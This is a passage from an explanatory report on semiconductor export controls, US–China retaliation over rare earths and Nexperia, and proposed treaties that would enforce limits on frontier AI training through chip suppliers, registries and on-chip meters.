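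The test can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away, because a busy network might also delay the answer from a nearby chip. An owner who wants to cheat would find it difficult to make a distant chip look close, because they can delay the signal but can't make it arrive sooner. Bangkok is only about 800 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's answer within about 5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. A chip in the same city can easily answer in that time, but this approach requires a server in or near every country where many chips are in use.

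The method has two main weaknesses. First, anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could use another machine near the server to respond in place of the missing chip. The key therefore must be stored in hardware that is very difficult to open, and each chip needs its own key so that breaking one does not compromise the others. Second, a smuggler can disconnect the chip, so the check achieves little unless a missing response leads to a consequence, such as an inspection or a halt in sales to the registered owner.

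Nvidia has already built part of a system for tracking chips after sale. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Reuters reported that the software could use signal delays to indicate which country a chip was in. Installation was optional in the original announcement. An honest operator might install the software to help find a stolen server, but a smuggler would leave it out. Nvidia now requires foreign rental companies to install it as a condition of sale, which closes some of that gap.

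Even perfect location verification would not catch a barred customer who rents a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would still be at its declared location. Finding that customer requires checking who uses the chip, and a Chinese company that rents through a foreign front company would be as hard to identify as one that uses a front to order from TSMC.

### The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act

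Two bills in Congress would put these controls into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced AI chips sold abroad. The draft allowed tracking through facility inspections, statements from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). These methods differ greatly in strength, so much would depend on which one the department chose. A smuggler could sign a false statement, and the New York prosecution suggests that even inspectors can be fooled.

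The AI Overwatch Act concerns sales rather than tracking. As Faisal describes the version before Congress in December 2026, it would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. For other advanced chips, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Trump's decision on the H200 shows why supporters want this, since he changed the policy on his own and BIS rewrote its rules to match.

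The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who helped write the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Its own software makes Foster's account believable, at least for a rough check of which country a chip is in.

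In 2025, Nvidia publicly argued that chips should have no back doors or "kill switches", because hackers and hostile governments could use them too. The concern is reasonable, since a flaw in a remote shutdown feature could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. Foreign buyers might also distrust American hardware, and China's regulators had questioned Nvidia about back doors. A location check does not need a kill switch. The chip only has to sign a number sent by a server and return it, which gives the server no control over the chip and no access to its data. The software that does this could still have bugs, so outside researchers should test it before millions of chips depend on it.

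Another industry group, the Information Technology Industry Council, argues that the chip bills could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy. This argument is weaker for sales in China, because Nvidia no longer forecasts revenue from licensed H200s there. Tatlow adds that Nvidia has no shortage of demand and can sell the chips elsewhere. Tracking could still drive away customers in countries that dislike reporting to Washington. How many would leave depends on whether rival chips improve, and for now the best alternatives outside China are also American.

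Neither bill would do much to limit AI development in the United States. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", which would exclude chips that stay in the country. Google, Microsoft and the other large American buyers could go on building data centres at home without reporting where their chips were. The same technology could track those chips, and some proposals for a treaty would register them, but American lawmakers have shown no interest in using an export bill to do this.

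Congressional leaders planned to attach both bills and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act had passed its House committee unanimously. A former congressional staff member had described Nvidia as the biggest opponent of both bills, but the company now said it supported limits on exports. The White House had not commented on the bills by 10 November. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours the bills, called White House support the remaining hurdle. Neither bill had become law by early December.

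## Retaliation: rare earths, Nexperia and chip design software

China buys its best chips and chipmaking machines abroad, but American and European factories buy rare earths and many simple electronic parts from China. In 2025 Beijing began to use that dependence as leverage. The United States lifted one of its export controls within six weeks, and by November the two governments had suspended several more.

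### How China came to control rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Most are fairly common, but they occur mixed together in the same ores and behave so alike chemically that separating them is slow work. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. It then repeats the step many times:

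final ratio of two metals = starting ratio × (gain per stage)^(number of stages)

If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.5, 17 stages multiply it by almost 1,000. Real plants need hundreds of tanks, because the ore contains many metals and each separation is imperfect. They also produce toxic and sometimes radioactive waste, which is one reason the industry moved to China from the 1980s on.

The most important use of rare earths is in permanent magnets, which go into electric car motors and missile guidance systems. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, two of the scarcer rare earths, keep the magnets from weakening when they get hot.

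The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths and refined about 91%. China also made about 94% of sintered magnets, the strong kind that motors use. New mines elsewhere therefore do little good without refineries and magnet factories. Until 2025 the main American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its output to China for processing.

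All Chinese rare earth refiners need the government's permission to export, although no single refiner is a chokepoint firm. China can therefore restrict exports faster than the United States could restrict ASML's, because it doesn't need to persuade an ally.

### Magnets for software, April to July 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes this as retaliation for American chip controls, but the timing suggests that the tariffs were the immediate trigger.

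The rule applied to every country, and officials were slow to issue licences. China exported about 1,240 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May, 74% less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan. Applicants also complained that Chinese officials wanted confidential details about their products and customers. Licensing thus gave Beijing information as well as control, much as SWIFT's records had for Washington.

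The two countries agreed on 12 May to cut tariffs for 90 days. Washington expected Beijing to resume magnet exports and accused it of holding them back. On 23 May BIS began sending letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the three companies that dominate chip design software, telling them they now needed licences to sell it in China. Synopsys, which earned about 16% of its revenue there, stopped taking new Chinese orders and suspended its financial forecasts. The United States also restricted exports of jet engine parts and of ethane, a raw material for plastics.

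Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the United States would lift its measures as the rare earths arrived. Negotiators settled the terms in London in June, and on 2 July BIS withdrew the software letters, 40 days after the first one. An older control on software for the most advanced transistors stayed in place. China's magnet exports had already risen to about 3,190 tonnes in June, more than two and a half times the May figure.

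The software was harder to replace than the magnets, but losing it took longer to do harm. A Chinese designer could keep using installed programs for a while without updates or technical support, and a chip takes a year or two to design, whereas a car factory can run out of magnets in weeks. If both sides had held out for two years, the software limits might have done China more damage, but American carmakers could not have waited that long.

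### China's copy of the American rules

The next round began on 29 September, when BIS issued the rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. On 9 October China answered with its broadest controls so far. It added five more rare earths, along with mining and refining equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. It also claimed authority over some goods made outside China, using rules that closely resembled American ones:

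| American rule | Chinese counterpart of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| De minimis rule: foreign goods with more than 25% controlled US content, or less in some cases | Foreign-made magnets and certain other rare-earth goods with at least 0.1% listed Chinese material |
| Foreign direct product rule: goods made abroad with US technology or tools | Rare-earth goods made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology |
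| Affiliates rule: companies at least half-owned by listed ones | Refusal in principle for listed buyers and companies at least half-owned by them |
| Licences for Americans who support advanced Chinese chip factories | Permission for Chinese citizens and companies to help foreign rare-earth projects |

The content test works like the American one. If a German company made €1,000 worth of magnets with €1 of Chinese dysprosium, it would need Beijing's permission to sell them to an American customer. The threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one, although Washington's 0% rule for some lithography machines is stricter. The Chinese rule covered specified rare-earth items, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), so a finished car did not need a licence just because it had magnets in its motor. Newspapers often described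 the rule more broadly, as covering anything with a trace of rare earths in it.

Even without inspectors in German factories, China could refuse to sell more dysprosium to a company that ignored the rule. The rules also targeted the chip industry. Officials would decide case by case on rare earths for making advanced logic and memory chips, which potentially gave Beijing a say over supplies to TSMC, the Korean memory makers and their toolmakers.

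Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff and controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended its October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule.

### When the year ran out

Both governments extended the suspension by two months shortly before it was due to expire in November 2026. On 9 November China's commerce ministry announced a new expiry date of 10 January 2027 without giving details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS kept the affiliates rule on hold until the same date. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that an extension would allow more time for economic talks. The two sides had proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts but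 had not finalised them, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

Within a week, the United States issued its rule on renting chips through foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction", Ganglani reports, but Beijing did not end the truce. By 24 November, Beijing had also extended its separate suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

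The new American rule may have drawn a mild response because much of its effect is still to come. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. That gives them until 17 February 2027, several weeks after the truce expires, so the two governments could still bargain over how strictly BIS applies the rule.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
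|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | in force |
| Chinese rules of October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for US buyers, December 2024 | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| US limits on design software, May 2025 | lifted in July 2025 |
| US affiliates rule, September 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, since 2022 | in force and extended |

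The April 2025 licences matter most in practice. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that they cover dysprosium and terbium and were never part of the suspension. Beijing can therefore slow magnet exports again by processing licence applications more slowly, without announcing anything.

Trump and Xi were friendly in public when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year.

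### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. Cars contain hundreds of them. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took over Nexperia in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule of September 2025 would have restricted Nexperia too.

On 30 September 2025, the day after that rule came out, the Dutch government took partial control of Nexperia under a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. It said it feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, was moving technology and production out of Europe. The order barred Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries worldwide from changing their assets, patents, business or staff for a year. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and placed nearly all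 of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

American pressure probably contributed to the Dutch government's decision to act. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to be exempt from the coming restrictions. The Dutch government said it had acted on its own concerns about Zhang.

On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments went through a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cut up the wafers and packaged the chips. Dutch legal power over the company did not extend to that plant.

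Other companies make similar chips, so Nexperia was not a chokepoint firm. But carmakers need months to test a replacement part before they can use it, and many had only a few weeks' stock. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico in late October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later estimated the cost at about 150 billion yen, or nearly $1 billion. Withholding a part worth a few cents can therefore exert strong pressure in the short term, even when it would be useless for enforcing a lasting agreement.

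China began exempting some civilian shipments in early November, after the meeting in South Korea. On 19 November the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

The company stayed divided after the retreat because the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia's headquarters had also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in October, saying the plant had not paid for them. By then the company had in effect split, with its wafer factories on one side and its largest packaging plant on the other.

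Each half of Nexperia has since been working to replace what the other supplied. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the Chinese half started looking for local wafers at the end of 2025 and had early production batches by July and August. Its head expected the three main product lines to need no foreign wafers by the end of 2026. He said each new 12-inch wafer yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as the eight-inch wafers it replaces, which is roughly in line with its larger area. He had an interest in reporting good progress, but the company has also cut some prices, which fits his account. The Dutch half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

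Nexperia's owners and managers are still fighting in court. On 11 November the Amsterdam court allowed its appointed officials to look for new investors (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). It ordered Wingtech not to interfere or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the ruling had no legal force in China, where a Dongguan court had already frozen 2.14 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is also claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others for disrupting its operations and building a competing supply chain, a claim Wingtech rejects (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

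The officials say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls in several major countries. Nexperia lost its Chinese factories because it obeyed the United States, and it could lose customers and suppliers elsewhere if it obeys China. ASML and TSMC are less exposed, because neither relies on China for most of its production.

### The American chip bills and China's draft controls on AI

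After news in July 2026 that the defence bill might include the MATCH Act and the two bills on AI chips, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Chow that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. He did not threaten any specific response.

Chinese state media have since covered European objections extensively. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the MATCH Act's reach over foreign companies. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quoted the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise". China's own suspended rules would reach foreign companies in much the same way, so Beijing seems to object less to the method than to being its target. If Congress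 passes the bills around the new year, China could respond by letting the suspension lapse on 10 January.

China has also proposed controls on its AI technology. Its draft of 16 October 2026 covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The 14 include models trained on the most sensitive national data and AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure.

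An AI model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, as the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* (2026) reports:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the rule would not restrict exports of technology that developers had already published. *Nanfengchuang* notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit but that their open versions would be exempt, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not. Consultation ended on 15 November. Until final rules appear, exporters must register certain transfers.

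The commerce ministry said the draft was partly meant to prevent misuse, citing AI that can write and modify malicious software (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). It was probably also meant to stop companies from leaving China. *Nanfengchuang* links the draft to Manus, an AI agent developer that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

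The draft rules would be weak retaliation. American companies have the most capable models, so a foreign customer that lost access to a Chinese model could switch to an American one, although it might pay more. The rules would help China keep its technology at home, but they would not give it the kind of power over other countries that it has through magnets.

### Deterrence or wasted leverage

The events of 2025 support the view that countries with their own chokepoints can deter others from using theirs. Washington withdrew the software limits within weeks, and each government shelved the broad rule it had issued that autumn. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the focus of trade tensions had moved from tariffs to export controls. Negotiators now bargain over these controls much as they used to bargain over tariff cuts.

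Deterrence has worked much better against new measures than against old ones. The United States kept its main controls on chips and tools, and China kept its licences for seven rare earths. The truce also didn't prevent the American rule of November 2026 or stop Congress from pursuing the three bills. The president can suspend BIS's rules to protect a trade deal, but legislators who want to limit his discretion have less reason to protect the deal.

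This kind of bargaining is bad for safety rules. The United States gave up its limits on chip design software because its factories needed magnets, regardless of how much those limits had helped security. A country facing a similar shortage might also stop enforcing a limit on AI chips.

Other observers think that each use of a chokepoint weakens it, because the victims look for substitutes. Japan did so after China held back rare earth shipments for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over islands. It financed the Australian company Lynas and reduced its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to roughly 60% over the following decade, but China remained its main supplier. Prices fell sharply after the crisis, and the American company that owned the Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt in 2015.

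Governments have tried to avoid a repeat. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the mine's new owner, MP Materials, and guaranteed it a price nearly twice the market rate. It also promised that all the magnets from a planned factory would have buyers for ten years. MP expects to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, a small percentage of world output. In May 2025 Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium commercially, in Malaysia.

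Buyers can also evade mineral controls by importing through third countries. After China banned antimony sales to the United States in December 2024, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped to more than 3,800 tonnes in five months, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so a good deal of what they shipped was probably Chinese.

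Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that American chip controls have been at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. It presents DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed, on the grounds that the company either did not need American chips or got them illegally. But DeepSeek's H800s were American chips that Nvidia had sold lawfully, so its success is little evidence of what a stricter control would have done. The essay is more convincing when it argues that China is better prepared for a long contest over supply chains, at least while the United States lacks its own refineries.

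How fast a chokepoint loses its value depends mostly on the product. Nexperia's Chinese half found new wafer supplies in less than a year. Replacing China's rare earth refineries and magnet factories will probably take most of a decade, and building a competitive EUV machine could take longer. When a short interruption ends in a truce, as it did with chip design software, most customers stay with their old supplier, but they have also learned to prepare for another cutoff. China therefore has good reason to use its control of magnets to seek concessions in the next few years, before new factories elsewhere weaken the threat.

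## Proposals to enforce a frontier AI agreement through chip suppliers

No government has used its chip suppliers to enforce a limit on AI that also applied to its own companies, but researchers have drafted agreements that would do so. These agreements would rely on the same firms as the export controls, but suppliers would also have to account for every AI chip they made, including those they sold at home.

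### Chips in return for safeguards

The less demanding design is the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield modelled on the nuclear bargain. Members would sell large numbers of advanced AI chips only to countries whose AI safeguards an international agency had verified. A country that failed the check could fix its rules and try again.

Belfield would start with a registry of chips, built on reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check random entries, and chipmakers would add security features to their products. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last phase. He expects this threat to work because chips improve so quickly that a buyer cannot rely on a stockpile for long.

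The agreement would need only a few supplier countries, some of which already cooperate through Pax Silica. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration that treats the security of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

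However, competition with China is a large part of what holds that group together, and Belfield thinks the agency behind his agreement would probably start without China too. He accepts that outsiders could resent the arrangement, as many resent the NPT, and would have more reason to smuggle chips or make their own. Nobody would have a convincing way to punish the United States under the agreement, either. Taiwan could in theory stop supplying Nvidia with chips, but it relies on the United States for its defence.

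### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much stricter draft treaty, which the United States and China would run together. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI far smarter than people could wipe out humanity if companies built it with today's methods. They want a halt that might last decades.

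The treaty sets its limits in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre.
- It bans further training of older models above 10^23, because people already have copies of many powerful models and no government could recall them.

These limits are low enough that the treaty would forbid the training run for V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek completed in 2024 using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

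Anyone with a computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to register all such clusters and would update the register every 90 days.

Article VI would put monitors in the factories that make AI chips and their memory, and halt production wherever monitoring proved impossible. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within one country, would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. China could therefore block an ASML machine bound for an Intel factory in the United States, which no existing export control allows it to do. The two governments could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year.

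A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to build forbidden AI would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They think it would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but saw no political will for it.

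### From lithography machine to data centre

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: tracking new chips into monitored sites, finding hidden chips that already exist, and checking how declared chips are used. Suppliers can help most with tracking. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make these chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres.

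The treaty leaves its monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written. Its articles and the firms' existing records suggest that the work could look like this for a typical Nvidia chip:

| Step | What the firm would report | Who would check | What a refusal to supply would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography (ASML) | location, servicing and lost connections of each machine | inspectors visiting chip factories | slow new factories; without servicing, cut output at old ones |
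| Foundry (TSMC) | wafers started, working dies and rejects for each design | inspectors stationed at the factory | stop deliveries after about 16 weeks |
| Memory (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | stacks made and who received them | inspectors comparing stacks with processors | stop deliveries after about 8 weeks, once stockpiles run out |
| Packaging (mainly TSMC) | serial number of each finished chip | inspectors comparing chips with dies and stacks | stop deliveries after about 8 weeks |
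| Sale and registry (Nvidia, server makers) | each buyer, and each planned move 14 days ahead | the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors may watch the move | leave the buyer with ageing chips |
| Monitored site (data-centre operator) | chips present and the jobs they run | inspectors, cameras, power and network meters | no immediate effect, but the technical body can have the chips switched off |

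At the foundry, inspectors would have to do something like the accounting that the IAEA does for uranium:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work

Suppose TSMC makes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, and 70% of the dies work, which gives it 42,000 good dies. If it reported that only 65% worked, 3,000 good dies would go unrecorded, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about ten days. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects as carefully as the good dies. The treaty treats a defective chip as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies that the chip has been destroyed.

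Memory is an independent check. If each processor needs eight stacks of memory, using those 3,000 missing dies would take 24,000 stacks. The cheat would need false records from a memory maker as well as from TSMC, and the two leading memory makers are in a different country from TSMC. A secret stockpile would weaken this check, and Huawei's purchases before the 2024 controls show that a buyer can build a large one.

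TSMC's location in Taiwan is a diplomatic obstacle because China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not in the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

After packaging, the registry would record each change of ownership, including the resales that Nvidia now loses track of. Under Belfield's version, the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip, which would give distributors their own reason to find out who their customers are.

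Inspectors at the monitored site would have to tell forbidden training from permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an existing model. They could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. They could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to users but not the traffic of a large training run.

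Automatic detection is less certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the training. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power, which is fairly easy when the chips are in one building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this method reliable.

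Huawei's processors would come through SMIC and use Huawei's own stock of memory, so a refusal by TSMC or Nvidia would hardly affect them. The treaty would put inspectors in SMIC's factories too, but they could get in only with Beijing's cooperation.

### Checks built into the chip

Suppliers could also build the means of enforcement into each chip. The foundry is the natural place to do it, since a treaty could forbid the factory to ship a chip without them. Ansari describes one such design, by James Petrie, which works like a prepaid meter:

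1. Thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs.
2. Each block holds an allowance, which shrinks as the chip works.
3. To get more, the chip produces a random number, and a regulator signs a licence that contains it.
4. The block checks the signature against a key fixed in the silicon and adds to the allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its circuitry and the chip stops working properly.

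The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks the real figure would be higher, because protection against physical attacks needs extra circuitry.

A regulator could then withhold a licence from a violator who already had the chips, which no supplier can do today. However, the meter counts the operations on one chip and does not show whether 10,000 other chips are working on the same training run, so inspectors would still need records from the whole data centre.

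These devices are years from widespread use. Ansari rated 20 hardware measures and found that the ones a treaty most needs, including on-chip meters and secure records of training, are among the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the devices and four more years before enough chips have them. If work started in early 2027, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2035. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) reached a similar view. It rated tracking shipments through manufacturers as ready to use, but gave its lowest rating to location checks in hardware and to methods of confirming that new chips contain the required devices.

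Scher and Thiergart describe a faster option for existing chips. Technicians would add a small secure processor and seal it with the AI chip in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and fitting another year. However, someone would have to locate the chips before technicians could fit the devices.

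A government might also tamper with the devices at the factory. Opening and altering thousands of chips one by one is impractical even for a rich state, but a back door in the design would affect a whole production run. Ansari considers such a back door the more serious threat from governments. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a security device designed by Nvidia, and American officials would suspect one designed by Huawei. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides may need to examine the designs and test finished chips.

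Many countries would object to foreign control of an off-switch for their AI clusters. One answer is to require several governments to approve each shutdown. Scher and colleagues also mention the more drastic option of letting the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would at least bind both sides equally, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

### The chips that already exist

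None of this covers chips sold before a treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

Most of the stock of AI chips should be easy to register because a few companies hold it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. However, knowing a chip's owner is not enough to locate it. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the stock, although it looked only for large data centres.

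The untraced chips could do a great deal. An H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in a real training run perhaps 4 × 10^14 of them are useful. The time needed for a run at the treaty's main limit is then:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

One per cent of the 3.36 million chips, or 33,600, would finish in about 21 hours. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and get about 11,700 chip-days, which would cut the time to about eight hours.

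That calculation overstates the danger in some ways. Many of the 3.36 million chips belong to smaller companies that would presumably declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The totals are also probably in H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's unit of computing capacity, rather than physical chips. One of Google's newest processors counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. And if 33,600 H100s were scattered among hundreds of owners, somebody would have to gather them in one place to complete a run in a day, where they would draw about 34 megawatts and be hard to hide.

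In another way the calculation is too reassuring, because a patient cheat would need far fewer chips. The table uses the same assumption of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It includes the treaty's limit on further training of older models, 10^23, and the higher bans in three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27:

| H100s | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
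|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 33,600 | 2 hours | 21 hours | 9 days | 2.4 years |

A thousand chips, only 0.03% of the 3.36 million, could reach the main limit in a month. The limit on further training is even easier to evade. A cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody would have to declare, could reach 10^23 in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions. They chose 16 chips partly because such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24. To protect the lower limit equally well, they would have to reduce the exemption to one or two chips, and far more people own that many.

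A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to enforce than the treaty's lower limit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and by then most of the chips would be obsolete or broken. But the ban would allow runs a thousand times larger than the treaty does, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can predict at what size a run becomes dangerous.

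Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to register, because their owners would have to admit how they got them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. That share makes sense if the 1.12 million chips attributed to China exclude smuggled ones, since 660,000 would then be 37% of about 1.8 million. In that case, the smuggled chips may be counted under the companies that first bought them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

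To bring chips into the open, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy them, or let owners keep them in a monitored site with subsidised electricity. Investigators would look for the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster (H100s) | Deadline for finding it | Time it needs to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
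| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |

In each case, investigators would find a cluster of that size just before it could finish a banned run, which leaves almost no room for delay. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, including the small ones that investigators are expected to take two years to find.

### Why hidden data centres escape first

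Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as clusters get smaller, the search for hidden chips is the first of the three enforcement jobs to fail, at around 10,000 H100s.

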